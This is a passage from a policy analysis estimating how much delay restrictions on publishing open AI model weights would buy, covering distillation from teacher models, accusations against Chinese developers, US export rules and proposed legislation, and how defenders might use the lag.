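Small replicas may also take longer than the formula predicts, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new design saves only about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Ho describes an experiment in which the advantage of a modern design over an old one grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute increased thirtyfold. If *a* is lower for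 small budgets, the short lag of K2 Horizon is even harder to explain.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time, and that nobody can use a model they didn't train. In reality, the leaders' budgets have grown faster than other people's and the leaders keep their best methods secret, both of which should make followers slower. Access to other people's models is the only departure from these assumptions that should make followers faster, so it is the most likely explanation for much of the gap between the formula and the observed lag.

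Developers building a replica from scratch can use existing language models. K2 Horizon's developers, for example, generated training data with other companies' open-weight models, and K2 Horizon's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train those models. Followers also know that the ability is achievable, which saves them from spending money on approaches that don't work. The formula's estimate of two to five years is therefore a better guide for a small group that has public text and code but no capable model to learn from.

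A richer group would have a shorter wait. A team with ten times Marin's compute would have an R of 20, and at *a* = 10 it could afford the run after 1.3 years on a fixed budget. A state or large company that can already pay for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has no wait under the formula. Its delay comes from assembling the hardware, working out the parts of the recipe that the leaders keep secret, and training the model.

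## How much do open developers depend on other companies' models?

Open developers can probably reach a given ability with several times less computing power by learning from better models that already exist. If a small team on a fixed budget lost all of that help, its lag would grow by perhaps six to nine months. That estimate is converted from patchy evidence about computing power, so it is much less reliable than a measured delay. Companies with plenty of chips seem to depend less on outside models. Microsoft built a model without them that roughly matched a closed model about four months older.

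### Why a teacher saves computing power

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student can solve a certain kind of programming task once in a hundred tries, learning the skill by reinforcement learning takes about a hundred attempts per success. Each attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and most yield only a failing score. A teacher whose developer has already spent the computing on failed attempts can produce a hundred worked solutions with roughly the same computing as the student's hundred attempts, and the student can learn from every token in them.

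Raw text is also an inefficient source because web pages and published code mostly show finished work. Few of them record how someone looked for a bug, tried a fix that failed and went back. A developer can have a teacher model write thousands of such records for the skill the student model lacks. But in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert says that most distillation consists of using a model to clean and refine existing data.

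*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) measured how much a small open-weight student model, Qwen3-4B, improved after training on larger models' task records. On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks carried out through apps, its success rate was 7% before this training. Training on records from the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B raised that to 35%, and training on records from OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna raised it to 48%. These gains are large, but the student was weak to begin with, and a model near the frontier has much less to learn from any teacher.

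Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that the best models now need to learn from a great many of their own attempts, and that generating those attempts accounts for most of the cost of reinforcement learning. Another model's attempts can't substitute for them. Distillation can make a model good enough to benefit from reinforcement learning, but the developer still has to pay to generate that model's own attempts.

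### Closed teachers and downloaded ones

A weight restriction would affect only the supply of downloadable teachers, because OpenAI and Anthropic would go on selling output as before.

Closed teachers are more capable, but their owners usually hide the full reasoning, forbid customers from using the output to build competing models, and can close an account. With an open-weight teacher, a developer sees all the reasoning and the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which is more informative than the one token it chose. Lambert notes that closed services don't expose enough information for the original form of distillation, which trains on these probabilities.

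Even after a worldwide ban on publishing weights, a replica team could keep using its downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a teacher. But a model from November 2026 wouldn't help with an ability that closed models first acquire in 2027, so a restriction would hinder replica teams very little at first and more over time.

Like K2 Horizon, Olmo 3 is a fully open model that relied on synthetic data. Lambert says Ai2 used millions of GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, along with cloud credits, to produce that data. Supercomputer time is only useful for this if the developer has the teacher model's weights. It is hard to establish how much Olmo 3 depended on particular teachers, partly because of the gaps Islam and Zaman found in its documentation.

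American companies use Chinese models as teachers too. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its model Inkling. A teacher used this way is probably easy to replace, since data for the first steps of post-training doesn't have to come from the best model available.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

The public argument is mostly about distillation from closed models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic concluded that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

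In July, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a blanket ban on open weights. Amodei wrote that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but cannot bring them level or ahead.

The exchange counts are measurements, although only Anthropic has the logs. The "few months" is an estimate given without a calculation. It also roughly describes the lag that anyone can observe. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The observed lag would be the same whether distillation accounted for most of the catching up or very little of it.

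Lambert estimates that the exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, come to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's. Olmo 3's post-training demonstrations had 20 billion. Lambert accepts that so much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but dismisses DeepSeek's share as negligible, perhaps too quickly. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and it needed only about 4 billion to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. However, some of DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were for grading answers, so the two amounts aren't fully comparable.

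The dispute resumed in July over Kimi K3, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through distillation. US officials said Claude Fable 5 was one of the models it had used. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July.

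Xian's reply is evidence against the idea that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mainly from Fable 5. It doesn't rule out Moonshot using Fable in a late round of post-training. K2 Horizon's post-training took under two weeks, and Anthropic says that MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Moonshot may also have had more time, because the dates in SemiAnalysis's study imply that Fable came out in early June. The reply also doesn't address older Claude models, which are the subject of Anthropic's February accusation.

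Other critics quoted by Shen said that the officials had given no evidence, or that a model's output isn't copyrighted. The copyright argument matters for whether distillation is theft but not for how much it helps. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports China's official position that its AI sector progressed independently. None of these replies includes a measurement either.

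Lambert agrees that distillation is widespread, but he doubts that it is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training or that anyone could easily express its effect as a time gap. He cites the need for reinforcement learning and says that data from a given teacher sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers have to work out case by case. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he predicts that changes to distillation, such as regulation, won't determine the balance between open and closed models.

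Lambert also argues that a student model can surpass its teacher. Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus for a time, and he attributes much of that lead to Anthropic distilling Opus into Sonnet. He thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to overtake American ones through distillation, but he doesn't rule it out. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic sells the models in question and supports limits on chip exports to China, while Lambert builds open models with synthetic data.

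### How large is the saving?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, is the most careful public attempt to estimate how much distillation helps. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai's GLM models) combined. Ho guesses that distillation can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though it may narrow the gap several-fold.

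Part of the evidence comes from DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a series of smaller Qwen2.5 models. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they needed several orders of magnitude less.

The MATH figure is a misleading guide to general ability. The student with 7 billion weights scored 92.8% on MATH, almost as high as R1's 97.3%. But it scored 55.5% against R1's 79.8% on AIME, a harder mathematics test, and 49.1% against 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. A narrow skill is much easier to copy than a broad one. This is bad news for defenders who worry about one particular skill, since the saving for that skill could be far larger than several-fold.

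For broader ability, Ho relies on two weaker comparisons. Olmo 3 competed with the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation because the developers also improved other parts of the process. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Reductions in tokens and weights are hard to convert into compute savings, and Ho calls the evidence patchy.

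To turn a compute saving into time, take the catch-up formula and ask how long a team on a fixed budget would have to wait for better methods to make up for the loss:

added months = 12 × ln(s) / ln(a)

Here *s* is how many times more compute the team needs without a teacher, and *a* is the factor by which methods improve each year. If methods improve tenfold a year, a team that needs three times as much compute waits 12 × ln(3) / ln(10), or 5.7 months.

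| Extra compute needed without a teacher | Methods improve 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 3× | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 6× | 19.6 months | 9.3 months | 7.2 months |

The waits in the right-hand column are probably too short. They use the overall estimate from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is based on models released between 2023 and 2025. Some of those models probably got part of their efficiency from teacher models, so yearly improvement would be slower without teachers. But a team with a growing budget would wait less than the table shows, and one with money to spare could buy three times the compute and not wait at all.

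### What developers have done without a teacher

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes the best test of that last possibility. Microsoft trained the model from scratch without distilling anyone else's model. It used no text generated by language models in pre-training and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. The model then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without starting from examples of reasoning.

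Microsoft AI reports that the result is competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, so the lag behind that model was about four months. The lag behind the closed frontier was probably longer, because Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line and the stronger Opus 4.6 was already out. If Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 reached the same level in late 2025, that lag was six or seven months. Both figures are within the four-to-eight-month range for the best open-weight models, some of which come from the companies accused of distilling Claude.

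The comparison has several problems. Microsoft chose the tests, and "competitive" is a loose standard. Microsoft also pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 GB200 chips, ten times as many as Marin had, and licensed some of its data. It has worked closely with OpenAI for years and may know more about frontier methods than an outsider. But it was also stricter about synthetic text than a team with no outside teacher would need to be, because such a team could still generate training data with its own earlier models.

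Pre-training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion). That is three times as much as K2 Horizon, which was trained with help from other companies' models. A several-fold saving from distillation would produce a ratio like this, but K2 Horizon also came out three months later and had a different design, so distillation can't explain all of the difference.

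Ho gives an older example from biology. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not the details of its training. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% in the field's main competition, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The academics came this close because they knew what was possible and roughly how to do it. Restricting weights or outputs would not take away that knowledge.

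### If the teachers disappeared

We can roughly estimate from these cases how much each kind of teacher matters to a replica. Every figure in the table is an estimate that assumes methods improve tenfold a year.

| Change | Added lag for a team short of chips | Added lag for a team with chips to spare |
|---|---|---|
| No new open-weight teachers | 0 to 4 months | Close to 0 |
| Closed companies protect their outputs better | 0 to 4 months | Close to 0 |
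| Both | 6 to 9 months | 0 to 4 months |

If new open-weight models stopped appearing, a replica team could use closed models as teachers instead. It would lose access to the teacher's full reasoning and token probabilities, and it would break the provider's terms. According to Lambert, no company has acted against smaller developers for doing so. The upper figure of four months assumes that the switch doubles the compute the team needs, which is a guess. A university that refused to break the terms would be worse off, because it could use neither new open-weight models nor closed ones as teachers.

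Better protection of closed models would at first mostly hurt open-weight developers. Replica teams would be affected later, once the models they download had become weaker teacher models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

Such a cut may not be decisive. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, still more than the 4 billion DeepSeek needed to distill R1, while a 99% cut would leave too little. The remaining tokens may also be less useful. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives results from Anthropic's own test of this. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair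 test, while one trained only on summaries of the reasoning still did well, scoring 71.8%.

Anthropic's protection also covers only its own models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports Anthropic's warning that distillers will move to less protected services unless other providers adopt similar defences. The estimate in the table's second row therefore assumes that all the leading closed companies adopt them, and it is close to zero if only one does.

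Without either kind of teacher model, a team short of chips would lose the whole compute saving. If that saving is three- to sixfold, the lag would grow by six to nine months, and K2 Horizon's nine-month lag at release would become 15 to 18 months. If methods improve only threefold a year, the lag would instead grow by 12 to 20 months. The full effect would be delayed because developers could still use models they had already downloaded to teach the abilities those models have.

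A team with spare chips could make up most of the loss by spending more, as Microsoft did. Chinese companies have far more money than a university, but export controls limit how many chips they can buy, so they may belong nearer the first column than the second.

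## How much delay would a weight restriction buy when other open weights exist?

At the end of 2026, an American restriction on publishing weights would cause almost no delay by itself, because the leading American companies already keep their best weights private and the best downloadable models are Chinese. If every major producer joined the restriction, a well-funded group would probably wait three to six months longer for a new ability. People who can't pay for a training run would wait longer, until somebody broke the rule or training became cheap enough.

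### What the United States has tried and proposed

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with exports of AI chips, but it also restricted exports of some model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the restriction covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also extended to weights that foreign developers produced with controlled American chips, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

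The rule did not control weights that are freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A company could therefore need a licence to send its weights privately to a foreign data centre, but not to publish the same file online. The security conditions for approved foreign data centres also exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

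Open releases could also shrink the list of controlled models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a closed model was exempt from control if it was trained with less compute than the most advanced published model. This exemption is sensible because controlling what people can already download achieves little, but compute is a poor measure of ability. K2 Horizon roughly matched GPT-5.2 with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold.

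The diffusion rule could have caused a delay only by preventing theft or stopping a private copy from leaking abroad. For example, it required a data centre to limit an interface to a narrow, secured set of functions if someone could extract the weights through it in six months or less. The Commerce Department later rescinded the rule, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

The next American control came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

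According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the government lifted the export restrictions on 30 June after a review.

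Anthropic's reply addressed only the demonstrated ability, so it doesn't prove that Fable 5 added nothing new. The directive interrupted a hosted service for 18 days but didn't delay the availability of weights, because Anthropic wasn't going to publish them. Z.ai launched the open-weight GLM-5.2 one day into the shutdown and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, cited the ban as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. The shutdown probably explains why Moonshot's Randy Xian dated Fable 5's public release to 1 July, although it first came out on 9 June.

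Kimi K3 turned the debate towards Chinese models. In late July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". OpenAI and Google signed the following weekend, but Anthropic didn't. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that in August the White House finished a voluntary review framework for AI models, which apparently leaves out open-weight models.

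Congress is considering stronger powers. Senators are discussing a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The bill could also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who lead the talks, had not published a text by mid-September, and negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

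Three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The members were still asking experts to comment on the bill's wording.

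Two other drafts are in circulation. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The other is Anthropic's. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker and might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

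A power to block releases could stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights. But Rozen's report names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies with the most advanced American models, and they already keep their best weights private. An American agency also can't order Moonshot to withhold its weights.

### The marginal risk argument

Opponents of restrictions often argue that one more open model changes little because people can already get similar help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing this marginal risk. An analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is without open models, considers the existing defences, and then asks how much risk open models add and how easily defenders could respond. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available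 at the time was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for most threats.

A 2024 report to the White House by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting the publication of weights, according to a summary by the advocacy group Public Knowledge. The report advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to preserve the option of restricting future models if their risks came to outweigh their benefits.

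That finding is over two years old, and open models were further behind closed ones then. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag is now about four to eight months, so defenders have had less time to study the abilities that a new open model gives people.

A bigger objection is that many small increases in danger can add up to a large one. Each developer can truthfully say that its new model is only slightly better than the last open one, while open models as a group become far more dangerous over two years.

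Developers who withhold weights together can delay an ability by more than the sum of the delays each would cause alone. Suppose three developers will publish weights with a new ability at months 5, 5.5 and 6, and a replica will be ready at month 12. If only the first developer holds back, the ability arrives half a month later. If only the second or only the third does, nothing changes. If all three hold back, the ability arrives at month 12, a delay of seven months.

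If others are about to publish similar weights, a developer that withholds its own buys little delay, and so does a country whose rule binds only its own companies. This is a bad argument against a joint restriction, which would bind the others too. Özcan and colleagues point out that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to open.

Some releases are also much more capable than any earlier open weights. On Artificial Analysis' new index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 14 points above the best weights then available to download, so Moonshot couldn't have defended that release by claiming that equally good weights were already online.

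### Estimates for different rules

If an ability first reaches customers in a closed model at month 0, the estimates below assume that downloadable weights have it by month 6, though the range is four to eight months. A well-funded team using public data and code might have a replica at month 9 to 12. That estimate falls between K2 Horizon's lag on its release day and the lag of a year or more that is typical of fully open models.

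A team with a university-sized budget would take longer, perhaps 12 to 21 months. The upper end is the average lag of fully open models over the past year, 17 months, plus up to four months because the team would have no new open-weight models to use as teachers.

| Situation | Who wants the ability | Available without the rule | Available with the rule | Delay bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab would keep its weights private anyway, and only its country restricts | Anyone | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
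| The lab would publish at once, and only its country restricts | Anyone | Month 0 | Month 6 | About 6 months (4 to 8) |
| All major producers restrict | Well-funded team | Month 6 | Month 9 to 12 | 3 to 6 months |
| All major producers restrict | Small team | Month 6 | Month 12 to 21 | 6 to 15 months |
| All major producers restrict | Someone who can't train a model | Month 6 | When a copy leaks or training gets cheap | Possibly years |
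| All restrict, and new data and code are closed too | Well-funded team | Month 6 | Month 9 to 12 at first, then later | 3 to 6 months at first, then more |
| All restrict, and new data and code are closed too | Small team | Month 6 | Month 12 to 21 at first, then much later | 6 to 15 months at first, then possibly years |

The first row is closest to the present American situation. The best open-weight model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, trails the best Chinese one, so blocking a release like Ergo's would not change when an ability first became available.

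The second row would apply if a leading American company decided to release the weights of its best model. Four to eight months is a substantial delay, and it would justify a power to block the release if the ability were dangerous enough. The foreign release might also come later than month 6, because foreign developers would not have the American weights to learn from.

The rows for a joint restriction assume that the lab keeps its own weights private and the rule stops everyone else from releasing theirs. The estimates in months are rough because no government has tried this. The restriction could delay a well-funded team by as little as one month, if downloadable weights would have taken eight months and the replica took nine, or by as much as eight months, if downloadable weights would have taken four and the replica took twelve.

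Closing data and code would do little at first because people would keep the copies they have, including K2 Horizon's training data and Marin's records of what went wrong. The effect would grow as the public methods became outdated. If secrecy cut the yearly improvement in the methods available to a small team from tenfold to threefold, the team would have to wait roughly twice as long on a fixed budget, according to the catch-up formula. A company like Microsoft, with its own researchers and licensed data, would lose much less.

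A weight restriction introduced now could only delay abilities beyond those of models whose weights are already published. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as capable as the best closed models were at the beginning of September by Raschka's measure, or perhaps as capable as they were a few months before that, if private tests are a better guide.

The level will also rise without another pre-training run, because people can improve the weights they already have. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score with about two months of post-training. Another group with a copy of GLM-5.2 might be able to do the same if it had Z.ai's skill and enough chips for reinforcement learning. A joint restriction might therefore delay such a group by less than three months in hacking. Old weights should give less of an advantage as the frontier advances.

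### Each user must train a replica

At present, Moonshot pays for one training run and anyone can use the result. Under a joint restriction, a team that trained a replica couldn't publish its weights either, so every group that wanted the ability would need its own training run or access to someone else's copy.

Renting the chips to train Marin's model would cost roughly $8 million, before salaries, post-training and failed experiments. This assumes a rent of $4 per chip-hour for the project's 768 chips over 113 days, or about 2.1 million chip-hours. At the same rate, the 64 chips needed to run Kimi K3 would cost about $6,100 a day. Many people would need to spend even less, since a hosting company would charge an estimated $46 for a full attempt on AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2.

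A government or large company can afford $8 million easily. For an individual or a small criminal group, the price is the obstacle, and it lasts until better methods bring the price down. The catch-up formula can turn that into years:

wait = ln($8 million / budget) / ln(a)

As before, *a* is the factor by which methods improve each year. The budget stays fixed.

| Budget | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 10× a year |
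|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |
| $100,000 | 4.0 years | 1.9 years |
| $1 million | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| $8 million or more | None | None |

These waits assume a run the size of Marin's. Copying a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same efficiency would cost over $1 billion. However, Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro for around $0.5 million. If its recipe works as well for finished models, even a group with $1 million may not have to wait.

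People with small budgets would probably get the ability sooner than the table suggests, because somebody would publish a replica illegally or lose control of one, and everyone could then get the weights. Suppose ten groups have replicas and each has a 5% chance of leaking its weights in a given year. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one leak in the first year is about 40%, and the average wait for the first leak is around two years. The 5% is invented, but even a small chance per group adds up across many groups.

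A joint restriction would therefore be most useful against people who have little money and can't get a leaked copy. It would do almost nothing against a state with its own data centres. Dario Amodei makes this point about China in Anthropic's July statement, arguing that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service.

Governments could also enforce a restriction through the hardware that training requires. An $8 million training run needs hundreds of chips in one place for months, so it is much easier to notice than a download. Under the diffusion rule, cloud companies were to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers were training a controlled model, and to ask whether those customers planned to export it. A similar check could catch some replica runs, but K2 Horizon's compute was far below the rule's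 threshold.

### Will others keep publishing?

The estimates for a one-country rule depend on foreign companies continuing to release strong open-weight models. In his May 2026 predictions for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that economics determines the supply of these models, because developers still have to find a business strategy that supports releasing them. He expected Chinese open-weight companies to have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, and thought this would affect their models' abilities three to nine months later.

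On that timetable, the effects would appear in 2027. There was no sign of them in November 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days behind the closed frontier on the Progress Index. One strong release doesn't refute the prediction, since Moonshot had probably raised the money for it months before.

Lambert also thinks other suppliers would step in. He considers bans on open models "impossible to implement" because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for many users. If the United States banned open models above some level of compute, another government could pay for one and publish it.

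If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, other governments might keep open models available, but with a longer lag behind the frontier. K2 Horizon came from a university in Abu Dhabi and Apertus from Switzerland, so strong, fully open models don't have to come from China or the United States. But both trail the best Chinese models.

Chinese policy could matter more than Chinese companies' finances. Özcan and colleagues describe China's 2023 rules for generative AI as covering both open and closed models but focusing on content, intellectual property and users' rights. Such rules give a company little reason to withhold a model for being good at hacking.

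China also gains influence from open releases. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese developers as the global default for open weights. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China's progress and would push users abroad towards Chinese models. Both are American policy arguments rather than evidence of Beijing's intentions, but they identify a real benefit China would give up by joining a restriction.

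The best reason to expect cooperation is that China is also vulnerable to misuse. Amodei thinks a limited agreement on AI and biological weapons may be possible because it would be in China's own interest. Chinese companies have also shown a little caution. For example, Z.ai decided to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. But two weeks is much shorter than the delays in the table, and an agreement limited to biology wouldn't stop the release of a model that is dangerous only because it can help with hacking.

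Continued Chinese releases in 2027 therefore seem more likely than not, though they depend on a few companies. If those companies stopped, an American restriction would become more useful. American open weights would then be the earliest route to a new ability, about six months behind the frontier if Ergo is typical. Blocking them would make a well-funded team wait another three to six months for a replica. This supports NTIA's advice to keep the option of a later restriction, even if a restriction today would achieve little.

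### Bans on hosting and business use

Some American proposals would restrict the use of Chinese models but not their publication. Lawfare describes a push to make companies liable for hosting these models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* links the possible sanctions to accusations of distillation.

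A hosting ban would not change when the weights became available. People in the United States and elsewhere could still download them from a foreign site. The ban would make the models less convenient for people who can't run them themselves, which most people can't do with Kimi K3. Some would give up and others would use a foreign host. A hosting company can also watch for abuse and refuse requests, so pushing a determined attacker onto private machines might make the attack harder to detect.

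A ban on business use would do even less against attackers. Amodei opposes one because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", though he admits it would protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic is one of those companies, so his position goes against its commercial interest.

These bans could still cause a delay indirectly by reducing Chinese developers' revenue. If Lambert is right that funding limits the supply of open models, losing American customers might delay or weaken their next release. The effect would be small if American companies mostly run the free weights on their own machines and pay the developers nothing. Sanctions that cut a developer off from investors or chip suppliers could have a larger effect.

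Amodei proposes three other measures: tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Unlike a weight restriction, chip controls slow every route that requires a large training run, including foreign open weights and foreign replicas. Better protection against distillation would probably add a few months of delay at most.

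Mandatory testing could stop a dangerous release before it becomes permanent. An article in Tech Policy Press likewise rejects a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. But if only American developers had to take the tests, foreign developers would still release weights at month 6. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that this would require the Chinese government's agreement.

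## Are a few months enough to prepare defences?

A few months is enough to fix one software flaw and get the fix to most users. It isn't enough to fix the thousands of flaws that AI models now find, or to reach machines that owners seldom update. Defences against a new disease take even longer. The three to six months that a joint weight restriction might add would therefore help mostly with slow defences, and only if people kept working on them.

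### Using the lag as a warning

Defenders can learn from closed models what attackers will be able to do some months later. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the cost of reproducing any given ability falls so quickly that keeping it from criminals indefinitely would take ever more intrusive controls, and would still fail. She would use the buffer to strengthen defences, including many that don't involve AI, such as training the operators of power grids and water systems, planning how to recover from a large attack, and stockpiling protective equipment.

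Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Governments and companies can delay when an ability becomes widely available, which is the purpose of restricting weights. They can also predict the ability earlier, so preparation starts sooner.

AISI calls the same interval "preparation time", but assumes that defenders have access to the best closed models. A hospital without that access gets advance warning but can't use those models to prepare.

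*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) says that once an AI ability has spread, defenders can make harmful use harder, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For example, a company could defend against AI-written phishing emails by hiding its staff's contact details, training staff to spot fakes, and keeping some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful. Bernardi and colleagues want AI companies to release models in stages to give people time to prepare these defences.

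Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, which is a good reason to doubt that people will use a few months' delay to prepare defences. A warning does little if the organisations that receive it lack the money, skills or authority to respond.

Toner herself worries that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Something like this has since happened with the post-training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

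### When does extra delay prevent harm?

Extra delay prevents harm to the extent that defenders use it and that it carries them past the time a defence takes. Suppose that a closed model gains an ability at month 0 and defenders start work immediately. Without a restriction, the ability becomes freely available after *L* months. The restriction adds *d* months, and the defence takes *T* months to put in place. Then:

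months of exposure avoided = min(*d*, max(0, *T* − *L*))

The table uses a lag of six months and a restriction that adds four.

| Time the defence takes | Exposed without the restriction | Exposed with it | Exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 8 months | 2 months | 0 months | 2 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 14 months | 4 months |

The restriction doesn't help the three-month defence, which would be ready before attackers get the ability anyway. It gives the eight-month defence enough time to be ready. The two-year defence benefits from all four extra months but still arrives more than a year late.

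The formula assumes that defenders work just as fast when they have more time. If a company responds to a later deadline by starting four months later, the restriction achieves nothing. Defences also arrive gradually because people update machines at different times, so each month of delay protects the machines updated that month.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

The best evidence on whether defenders use a head start comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. By 22 May, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access.

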